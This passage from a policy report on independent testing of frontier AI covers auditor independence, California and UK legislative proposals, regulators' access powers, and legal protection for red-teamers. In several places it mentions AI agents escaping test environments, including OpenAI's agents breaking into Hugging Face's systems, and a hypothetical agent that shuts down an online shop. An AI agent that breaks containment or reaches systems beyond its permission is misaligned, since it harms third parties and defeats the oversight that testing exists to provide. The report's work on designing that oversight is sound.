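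Accepting the credits was still sensible. Without them METR would have had to raise the money or do less work, and OpenAI was unlikely to get a favourable report by giving METR access to its own product. But the sum shows why small testers struggle to cover their own costs. Twenty-five investigations at $400,000 each would use up CAISI's $10 million budget. For a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold, $400,000 is less than 0.01% of revenue. A law could therefore require developers to provide the computing a test needs as part of the access they owe, so that testers wouldn't have to ask for it as a favour.

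### Lessons from financial audit

Accountants have faced the same conflict for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Under the Act, companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. The Act also bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. A separate board, funded by a compulsory fee on companies, inspects audit firms' work. An accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's senior finance executives worked on its audit at that firm within the past year.

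Several of these rules would suit AI. A verifier that also sells a developer safety consulting could lose that income as well as its testing fee if it displeases the developer. AB 1405 bars such a firm only if the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or if it would be checking its own work. A flat ban on testing consulting clients would be easier to enforce. Inspection would be even more useful. If CAISI repeated a random sample of private tests, it could discover within months that a verifier had stopped looking too early, without waiting for a disaster.

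Financial auditors also had agreed standards to check the books against, which AI testers lack. Without such standards, a buyer can't easily tell a thorough test from a quick one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues try to fix this with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

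If a law required every report to state its level, a developer could no longer present a week's work as a full examination. A regulator could also set the level, which would stop testers from competing to offer the least intrusive audit. Testers would still have an incentive to be lenient within a given level, so the choice of tester would still matter.

### Letting the state assign the tester

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the plan, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider assigning verifiers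 to developers. Developers would still pay the fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

Assignment addresses the problem Saurous described. A tester can't lose a developer's business by writing a harsh report, because the developer didn't choose the tester. The developer could still offer jobs to the tester's staff or buy other services from the same firm, so assignment would work best alongside the bans on both.

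If the state chose the verifier instead of the developer, an official could send a strict verifier to one company and an indulgent one to its rival, or favour a firm with political friends. Drawing lots among the qualified verifiers would prevent most of this. A random draw could send a team that specialises in cyberattacks to test for biological risks, so the state would need separate lists for different kinds of expertise. A draw would offer little protection if a list had only two or three names.

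The state should also set or cap the fee, since a developer with no say in choosing its tester couldn't shop around for a better price. A surcharge based on a percentage of the fee would give the state a small reason to tolerate high fees. CalCompute might eventually help testers analyse their results, but it couldn't run a closed model unless the developer handed over the weights.

Changing verifiers often would also create problems, because each new team would need time to learn how a developer's systems work and would be another possible source of leaks of confidential material. Assignments of two or three years would limit both problems. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom's executive order asked for advice on placing independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Monitors working there every day would learn even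 more, but they might also come to think like the laboratory's staff.

These are still recommendations. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If the FRONTIER Act passed first, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about outside audits and verification. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no such duties, but California could not then add the compulsory testing that Newsom wants.

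### The industry's objections

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations opposed AB 1405. They argued that an auditor needs recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and a real prospect of punishment for misconduct, and that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee responded that if the lack of a framework was the main obstacle to independent oversight, the state should build one.

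The Chamber made a stronger objection to SB 813 in 2026, when the bill proposed a seven-member commission to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The Chamber doubted that any seven people could know enough. The enacted law has no commission and instead uses working groups, as the committee suggested, made up of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups bring in more knowledge, but they also give the industry a say in writing the criteria for its own testers. The agency will have to make sure that the companies' engineers advise on what is technically possible without deciding how strict the tests should be.

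TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio was considering its own scheme for verifiers and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. A developer might have to pass several audits that used different methods to answer the same question. SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere, which should remove some of the duplication. The objection is weak against SB 813 because the bill doesn't oblige developers to do anything. It would matter much more if several states made testing compulsory, and a single federal standard would then be the simplest solution.

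The industry's complaint about a shortage of qualified auditors will take longest to resolve. California can publish its criteria by May 2027, but training enough people to meet them will take longer, and developers are competing to hire the same people. A compulsory scheme could start with the few largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, and extend to others as more verifiers qualify.

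## What powers would a UK statute have to give the institute?

A UK statute would need to let a public body learn of new models before their release, demand access to them, send in outside testers and penalise developers that refuse. That body would probably not be AISI, because in 2026 two parliamentary committees and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, all called for a new regulator. AISI could test models for that regulator without policing companies itself.

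### What committees and researchers have proposed

In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the fullest plan for frontier models. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as the work of opponents.

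Three of the gaps concern testing directly. No public body has a legal right of access to models, no independent body has to verify a developer's safety claims, and developers don't have to produce safety evidence before they release a high-risk system. The committee values AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI early access to models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

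At a hearing in October, the committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers said they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to SCL, the Society for Computers and Law. Two companies could therefore find the same weakness and reach opposite decisions about release.

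The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". The duty to substantiate claims matters as much as the right of access, because a state with only a right to test must find the danger itself, and a model that nobody has had time to test can still go on sale. Requiring evidence before release would make developers responsible for ensuring that their models are properly tested.

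The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar case in July. It praised AISI's technical ability but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action, leaving a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its proposal for a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, had already argued for the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI should be "safe before sale", partly because people will not trust it otherwise.

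The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers far more than frontier models. The committee's 12 MPs and peers held ten hearings and looked at uses such as profiling prisoners, flagging workers for discipline and scanning faces in public. They concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also reports that regulators can neither test a system before release nor prevent its release.

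The human rights committee proposes a single independent regulator that would set codes of practice and impose sanctions, ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Prior approval is a stronger power than a right to test, because it keeps a model off the market until the regulator agrees. It would also mean much more work, because a recruitment tool can threaten people's rights even if it is far less capable than frontier models. The regulator might therefore have to approve thousands of products as well as a few very capable models.

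The human rights committee published its report on 14 September. Ministers had two months to reply, but they do not appear to have done so by early December. On the same timetable, a reply to the business committee would be due in January 2027.

Ministers' public remarks suggest that they will resist a bill. At Labour's autumn conference Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but nobody has forbidden it to train. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not help AISI test models, because most of the models it wants to examine come from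 abroad and copyright gives it no right to see them.

On 6 December, Reynolds rejected a law for fear of losing access to foreign models. He also said that no single country could pass a law to deal with the problem, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). This second argument is stronger against a British attempt to slow AI development worldwide than against a British right to test models on sale in Britain.

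Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. They had not used this power by mid-October, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The power's focus on illegal content probably makes it a poor basis for testing whether a model can run a cyberattack, so a general testing power would need a new Act.

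### The powers in outline

The table lists each power alongside British support for it and an existing rule that Parliament could adapt. On security, it draws on *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI.

| Power or duty | British support | Rule to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models the law covers | Business committee: designated high-risk systems | EU class of models with "systemic risk" |
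| Notice of a release | Implicit in the human rights committee's prior approval | EU duty to notify the Commission |
| Information requests | Business committee: developers must substantiate safety claims | Article 91 of the EU AI Act |
| Access orders | Ada Lovelace Institute; business committee | Article 92 of the EU AI Act |
| Appointing outside testers | Business committee: compulsory independent verification | Section 166 reports on banks |
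| Ban on obstruction | Implicit in the business committee's "meaningful access" | EU ban on constraints that impede a test |
| Confidentiality and security | Hurel and colleagues | EU rules on professional secrecy |
| Secure funding | Business committee: resources for state expertise | CBEST, under which banks pay for their tests |
| Publication | Business committee: a right to know the evidence behind safety limits | Illinois's public audit summaries |
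| Retesting | Business committee: reassessment after material changes | CBEST tests after a cyber incident |
| Penalties for refusing access | Human rights committee: sanctions | EU fines |

### Which models, and how early

Labour's manifesto promised rules for only a handful of companies. OpenAI also wants mandatory rules, including independent assessment, to focus on the largest developers, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article notes OpenAI's self-interest, since rich companies can more easily afford expensive tests. If the law exempted small companies, however, the tests would give OpenAI little advantage over them.

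The duties should fall on developers, not on the businesses that use their models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that a regulator can ask the frontier companies once to make their models resist jailbreaks, or ask thousands of intermediaries who have neither the expertise nor the means to do so. Ritchie compares AI to cars, for which Britain regulates both the driving and the seatbelts.

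A developer's size is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. A small laboratory could build a model that helps people design pathogens, while a large company might release a harmless translation tool. But a law that covered only "dangerous" models would be circular, because often nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone tests it.

Banning the most powerful AI systems would first require a power to access models, because somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the ban applied. Alex Sobel's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, for example, defines it by a system's ability to get round or disable the authorities and so seriously damage national security, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, also wants to prohibit systems that could escape human control,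 and this ban would require the same testing.

A statute could cover every developer that spends more than a set amount on training, and let the regulator add a particular model if there is published evidence of a serious risk. Ministers would need to revise the threshold as training became cheaper, with Parliament's approval. A developer should be able to appeal against the addition of its model, since it could lose months of work as a result.

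The regulator needs notice before a developer releases a model covered by the law. Otherwise it might first hear of the model on launch day, when the public is already exposed to any fault. If the law required 30 business days' notice, a developer planning a release on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to notify the regulator by 18 January. That would leave ten business days to arrange access and 20 to test the model. The EU Code of Practice sets 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations.

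The regulator would have to keep the release date secret, because rivals and investors could profit from knowing it. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the notice period, since waiting would leave users exposed to a known fault. Routine updates could be exempt too.

Some dangers arise before a model is released, so notice of its release would come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a company might use a powerful model in its own research for months without selling it. The business committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development. Requiring a second notice when a company starts using a new frontier model widely among its own staff would alert the regulator to these cases without making the company report every experiment.

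Ritchie would start with the Seoul voluntary principles, in which most frontier companies have already promised to identify and manage risks, test before deployment and tell governments how they did it. If a statute enforced those promises, developers would find it harder to argue that the duties were unreasonable, though they could still dispute who should do the testing.

### Access for testers

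The institute should be able to request information from the developer, so that testers with only 20 days don't spend them rediscovering what the developer already knows. A request could cover the developer's own test results, its list of known vulnerabilities, the design of its safeguards, and near misses, which the business committee wants companies to report anyway. The institute should state the purpose of each request and ask only for what that purpose requires. Confidential advice from a company's lawyers should stay confidential. The statute should also limit prosecutors' use of compelled answers against the engineers who gave them, because engineers would otherwise have good reason to say as little as possible.

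Documents can't replace testing, and developers have not always allowed it. In 2024 a different Commons committee found that some developers had not given AISI access before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. In September 2026 AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express reports that Narayan later said he was confident AISI could test the latest generation of models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

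An access order would specify the model, the date and the level of access. Parliament could borrow the EU's wording, which covers weights and the computers that run the model, to avoid a long argument over what "access" means. As in the EU, the order should require only the access needed for the test's purpose.

The developer should get written reasons for the order and a quick appeal, perhaps to the Upper Tribunal, which already hears challenges to the FCA's decisions. An appeal should not automatically suspend the order, because a developer could then appeal on the day it received the order, release the model on schedule and argue about the test afterwards. The tribunal could still suspend an order that risked real damage, such as one requiring the developer to send model weights to an insecure laboratory.

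AISI's own staff can't test every covered model thoroughly, so the regulator also needs the power to appoint outside testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British firms that check models used in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal is meant for government purchasing, but the regulator could also commission testers from among the certified firms. A developer should be able to object to a tester with a conflict of interest or weak security, but not to choose the replacement.

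A developer could grant access and still undermine the test, for example by allowing only 100 queries a day, blocking the testers' accounts or quietly giving the testers a more cautious version of the model. The statute should prohibit all of these as obstruction. It could also require a senior manager to certify that the tested version is the one the company will release, which would discourage substitutions the testers could not detect.

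The developer must still be able to stop a dangerous test. If an agent gets out of its test environment and starts attacking someone else's server, nobody should have to wait for the regulator's permission to shut it down. The developer should report the stoppage at once and resume the test once it is safe, so that it can't use an emergency as an excuse to end an embarrassing test.

### Secrecy, money and publication

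Developers will object that outside testers could leak their most valuable secrets. Hurel and colleagues take this risk seriously but recommend that security concerns not block safety-critical evaluations. They use a matrix that relates access to risk, and a statute could likewise base its security duties on the type of access and the risk it carries. A tester who sends prompts over the internet may need little more than a secure account and a duty of confidence, while one who works with model weights may need a security clearance and a guarded room on the developer's premises.

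These duties should bind AISI's staff and the regulator as well as private testers, with criminal penalties for anyone who deliberately leaks a trade secret. The offence would need an exception for whistleblowers who report a danger to the authorities, since the business committee also found that whistleblower protection was too weak. Trade secrecy should affect where a test takes place and who sees the results, but it should not exempt a model from testing, because every frontier model contains trade secrets and would therefore qualify for the exemption.

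Testing also needs money that a minister can't withdraw after an unwelcome finding. The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Mint, but no Act guarantees its funding. If the six largest developers paid AISI's whole annual budget of about £66 million, they would pay an average of £11 million each. The largest companies could afford fees on that scale, but a small one could be ruined, so fees should rise with a developer's spending on AI.

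Parliament should approve the level of the fees. Fines should go to the Treasury, because a regulator that kept them would have a financial reason to find fault.

The business committee's principle on publication is that companies, the public and Parliament have a right to know who sets safety limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. A statute could require a public summary of each test after the developer has had time to repair the faults. It would need to set a deadline for publication, or a developer could keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repair. Computer security researchers often give companies 90 days before disclosing a flaw, which would be a sensible starting point.

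The developer should see the draft and be able to publish a reply, but not rewrite the findings. The summary should leave out working jailbreaks and anything else that would help an attacker. If a weakness has no fix after 90 days, the regulator could describe its severity without explaining how to exploit it.

### Retesting and penalties

A test shows only how a model behaves under the conditions of that test. A developer could pass with strict filters and loosen them a month later, or give a chatbot control of a web browser and an email account. Either change would alter the risk, even if the model's weights stayed the same. The business committee would therefore require reassessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use.

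"Material change" needs a definition, because developers adjust their products constantly. The regulator could publish examples, such as a new ability to act online or the removal of a filter against weapon instructions. Developers would report such changes, and testers would re-examine only what each change might affect. A new browsing tool would call for another cyber test but probably not another test of biological knowledge.

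None of these powers will work if refusing costs a company less than cooperating. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a 30-day violation would cost $30 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion. A company might pay that to launch a month before a rival. The Online Safety Act is a better model for Parliament because it lets Ofcom fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

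Fines for refusal should grow with each day of delay, and a developer that makes an honest mistake and corrects it should pay little or nothing. The duty to substantiate safety claims would also push developers to cooperate, because one that kept testers out would have no independent evidence and so would be in breach however safe its model was. The regulator could then hold back the release only if it had the necessary powers over deployment. Collecting a fine from a company with few British assets would be harder than imposing one.

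### Should AISI enforce the law itself?

The simplest arrangement would give all these powers to AISI. A petition on Parliament's website, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), proposed that AISI evaluate models before release, block those that pose a threat and place teams inside other regulators. The petition attracted very few signatures, but it reasonably argues that AISI already has the expertise, and that a legal footing could protect its impartiality and help it survive a change of government.

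A single body would also act faster. If an AISI tester found that a model could take over a hospital's computers, a colleague could issue an order the next day. With two bodies, the second might spend weeks checking the first's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute prefers a dedicated regulator, but its complaint about the gap between finding risks and preventing them gives this argument some support.

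The shortage of skilled testers does not clearly favour either AISI or a new regulator as the enforcer. Few people can red-team a frontier model well, and a new regulator might hire them away from AISI. But if AISI enforced the rules itself, that would also take up their time. A tester whose finding led to a fine could spend months preparing evidence for an appeal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They were writing about other possible additions to AISI's work, but enforcement would stretch the staff at least as much.

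Research and enforcement also require different habits. A researcher should publish a surprising result while it is still uncertain, so that others can check it. An enforcer has to treat competing companies alike and be able to defend its decisions before a tribunal. If AISI did both jobs, its lawyers might hold back tentative findings that could weaken a case, and a developer could use AISI's published doubts to challenge an order.

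The strongest reason for separation is that companies might hide weaknesses from a body that could fine them. Ritchie, who supports regulation, considers this a serious concern and would keep the two bodies apart, with strict limits on what they share. According to the article, companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to existing regulators such as Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority.

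Companies may not stay candid under the voluntary system either. If AISI tells a company about a new danger and the company does nothing, someone harmed later could use the warning to sue for negligence. Ritchie expects companies to have less reason to share their models as the models become more dangerous. If so, a law that protected candour would replace voluntary openness that was already declining.

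These arguments favour a separate regulator, which the two committees and the Ada Lovelace Institute also want. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an analysis of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. But strict limits on what AISI can share could recreate the gap that the regulator is meant to close. If AISI found a serious danger in a voluntary test and could tell nobody, the regulator wouldn't know about it.

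Parliament could avoid this by treating voluntary and compulsory tests differently. What a company showed AISI voluntarily would stay with AISI, and the regulator could not use it to impose a fine. AISI would have to warn the regulator only if it found a serious danger in a voluntary test and the developer refused to deal with it. When the regulator ordered a test, AISI or a commissioned tester would carry it out and report everything to the regulator.

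The warning would name the model and the kind of danger but would not include the company's documents. The regulator could then issue its own access order and collect its own evidence, though repeating part of the test might take days when speed mattered. In return, a developer willing to fix its known weaknesses could give AISI a list of them without supplying the evidence for a case against itself.

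Under this arrangement the regulator would need lawyers, investigators and enough engineers to understand a technical report, but it could leave most of the red teaming to AISI and private firms. The Act should still establish AISI in law, with guaranteed funding and a right to publish. At present a minister could close AISI or tell it to stay silent without asking Parliament, and a regulator that relied on it could then lose its evidence.

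## What legal protection do outside testers need?

Outside testers need protection from prosecution, from lawsuits and from losing access to the models they study. A law that created access orders could give most of this protection to testers a regulator appoints. Uninvited researchers have much less protection, and the British government's planned defence for security researchers would help few of them. Neither group may break into a third party's computer, even with the developer's consent.

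### The risks of testing uninvited

If a researcher uses an ordinary chatbot account to try to get instructions for making nerve gas, the most likely penalty is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. A developer can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing, and some researchers had lost accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

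The paper also reports that fear of the consequences gives researchers an incentive to pick safer subjects, such as text instead of images. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who wanted better protection, so it doesn't measure how much research the terms prevented.

Prosecution is less likely but more serious. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to access programs or data when you know you lack authorisation. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison. A paying customer may send prompts to a chatbot, but it is unclear whether that permission covers a jailbreak that the terms forbid. A researcher would be at greater legal risk if a prompt exposed another customer's data or let her run commands on the developer's servers.

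The Act has no public-interest defence. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a senior police officer told one researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers replied that they can't get professional insurance or instruct their staff based on an informal assurance.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also prohibits unauthorised access. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to see information don't break this law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The ruling makes it harder to treat a breach of a chatbot's terms as a crime, though a company can still sue under the Act if it lost at least $5,000. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning work that aims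 to find or fix a security flaw and avoids harm to the public.

Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports a campaign group's list of countries that protect researchers, which includes the US. If the listing is based on the Justice Department's 2022 policy, it overstates the protection, because the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies and the department can change it without Congress. The policy also covers only research on security flaws, so a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal users might not qualify.

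Copy-protection law can apply if a researcher breaks a technical lock, for instance by decrypting a model stored on a phone to inspect its weights. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits this but has an exemption for security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for research into AI bias and similar harms. It found that many of the obstacles researchers described, such as having their accounts closed, came from developers' own controls, so an exemption would not have removed them.

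A tester who gets an AI system to explain how to make nerve gas then has the instructions on her laptop. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Academic research counts as an excuse, but a tester at a private firm would have to persuade a court that her work deserved the same treatment. US secrecy law can also cause trouble, because the government treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when a private person works them out.

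### What a government commission changes

Today a commission from AISI would not remove these risks by itself, because AISI can pass on only the permission that developers give it. An access order under a new Act could do more:

| Risk | Effect of an access order |
|---|---|
| Prosecution for unauthorised access | Protects testers on the developer's systems if the Act authorises the test, but not on anyone else's |
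| Closed accounts and lawsuits over terms of service | Removes both risks if the order overrides the terms |
| Copy-protection claims | Avoids them if the developer must supply an unlocked copy |
| Possession of dangerous information | Helps to prove a reasonable excuse, but testers may still need a specific defence |

The new Act should state plainly that testing under an order is authorised. Otherwise a developer could claim it had not consented to a particular attack. The Computer Misuse Act already allows for conduct that another law authorises or requires. In 2024 Labour, then in opposition, proposed a similar exception in the definition of unauthorised access, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 52*.

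Dangerous information needs separate legal treatment because the technology testing defence covers illegal images but not weapon instructions. A new defence could be limited to named testers who store the material securely and delete it on time.

### The safe harbour proposal

Most outside researchers will never work under a government order. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers promise these researchers two kinds of safe harbour. The idea came from computer security and from earlier proposals to protect people who study social media, and their paper became the starting point for the debate about safe harbours for AI research.

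Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules on reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour would stop the developer from suspending those researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little use to a researcher whose account has been suspended.

An attacker could also claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account. Developers would then have less chance to favour researchers who agree with them, a problem the paper reports in companies' own access programmes. Alternatively, a developer could keep control of accounts but give suspended researchers an explanation and a fair appeal. This would be easier to set up, but a researcher might wait weeks for a decision.

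A technical safe harbour limits what a tester can measure. OpenAI relies partly on detecting and banning suspicious users, so a tester with a protected account can't tell how well that defence works. To find out, she would need a second, unprotected account and a promise that losing it would not affect the first.

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour in early 2024 to cover some research on model safety, after seeing a draft of the proposal. Developers have also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but it chose who could take part and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. Such a programme falls well short of the 2024 proposal because it gives only selected people permission to attack and lets the company control what they publish.

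Policy experts such as Bommasani and colleagues have taken up the idea of legal protection for outside testers more fully than legislators have. No British or US statute appears to give AI testers general protection. A developer's promise of protection is still useful, but the developer may be able to change it, and it doesn't bind prosecutors.

### Britain's planned defence for security researchers

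In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act. Two months later, opposition MPs tried to add reviews of the Act to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for important services and their suppliers. They withdrew the clauses after ministers gave assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

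In the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out plans for new laws, the government moved the reform to a future National Security Bill. Peers raised the subject again that summer, and the government confirmed the plan, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December. The National Security (State Threats) Act, passed in the summer, is a separate law.

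People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she found a weakness, so she couldn't confirm that it was real or measure how serious it was. Only British nationals accredited through the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, a group that officials put at about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would not be allowed to direct anyone else to do the work.

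Almost all of these conditions would exclude AI red teaming. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts, which is not scanning, and they keep going after the first success to learn whether an attack works reliably. Many testers are academics or live abroad. Testers also use AI agents to run attacks, and the plans did not address whether an agent's work would count as the researcher's own.

The government fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The industry answers that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US all have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. The lack of reported problems is weak evidence, but the government could reduce the risk by basing the defence on what a researcher did rather than which certificate she holds.

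According to Computer Weekly, Portugal's 2025 law protects people who act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful methods such as installing malware, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, likewise wants courts to consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to limit the risks. Labour's plans in government are narrower than its 2024 proposal in opposition, which included a defence for actions necessary to detect or prevent crime. The Home Office says it is still refining the plans.

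### Why a developer's permission stops at its own systems

OpenAI can let testers attack its own models, but not Hugging Face's systems. Under the Computer Misuse Act, consent must come from someone entitled to control access to the program or data. Without that rule, a developer and a tester could agree to put a third company's customers at risk. The government can't supply that consent by commissioning a test, unless Parliament creates a power like the warrants that let intelligence agencies hack computers.

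This became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents escaped from developers' tests. Developers often rent the computers that run their models, so testers who want to attack the servers as well as the model may need permission from the cloud company as well as the developer, even if the test is well contained.

When an AI agent breaks into a system by itself, it is unclear whether anyone has committed a crime. Under the basic British hacking offence, a person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. A tester who believes her agent is in a sealed environment has no such intention. If she then sees it inside a stranger's server and lets it continue out of curiosity, prosecutors would have a much stronger case.

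### Who pays when a test harms someone else?

Suppose AISI commissions a private firm to test an agent, and the agent escapes and shuts down an online shop for two days, costing it £2 million. The shop would probably have to sue for negligence, and the right defendant would depend on what went wrong:

- The testing firm would be the obvious target if it had ignored the containment plan.
- AISI might be liable if its plan had required a live internet connection without good reason. It would not usually be liable for the firm's own carelessness, because the firm is an independent contractor.
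- The developer might be liable if it had hidden the fact that the agent had escaped before.

The shop could still lose a negligence claim, because English courts rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, such as missed sales, when the two sides have no prior relationship. The claim would also fail if everyone took reasonable care and the agent escaped anyway.

Product liability, which can make a producer liable for a defect even if it was not careless, would not help much either. Current British law covers injuries and damage to private property but not a business's lost sales, and a developer could argue that it had not yet supplied an unreleased model to anyone. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating AI systems as products, however they are supplied. Courts could also presume a defect where proof was exceptionally difficult, according to Gen Temizer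 Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That would help an injured person who cannot inspect the model, but the consultation runs until January 2027 and any law would come later.

The shop would be more likely to get its money if the tester had insurance that covered AI. Insurers have asked governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want a quick answer either way. Policies also have limits, so if the firm had £1 million of cover and few assets, half of the shop's loss would remain unpaid even after the shop won in court.

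Brundage and colleagues warn against a safe harbour that leaves a "liability gap", in which nobody has to answer for the harm. A law that protected testers from lawsuits by anyone would create such a gap, but a developer's promise not to sue them would not.

For commissioned tests, the fairest solution is for the state to compensate the victim first and then recover the money from anyone at fault. The public benefits from the test, and the shop never agreed to take part. The risk of having to repay the state would keep testers careful, and a small addition to developers' fees could pay for accidents that were nobody's fault.

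The US has so far relied on guidance. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and the White House called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. Neither gives victims a right to compensation, but the practices could help a victim in court, because a tester that ignored them would find it harder to claim it had been careful.

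### Who may disclose a weakness, and when?

Testers should normally tell the developer first, since only the developer can repair its model. But some flaws affect others too. When OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to reach Hugging Face, the people who maintain that software also needed to know. If a jailbreak works on models from five companies, a tester who tells only one of them leaves the other four exposed. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had no agreed rules for disclosing flaws, so some shared their results only with close contacts. If a public body could pass a warning to every affected company, researchers wouldn't have to find the right person at each.

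Existing reporting laws cover little of what red teams find. Arthur Cox's *Data And Digital Podcast Series* (2026) notes that vulnerability reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is already in force. But the duty falls on manufacturers and concerns flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so it would not cover a jailbreak that only a tester has used.

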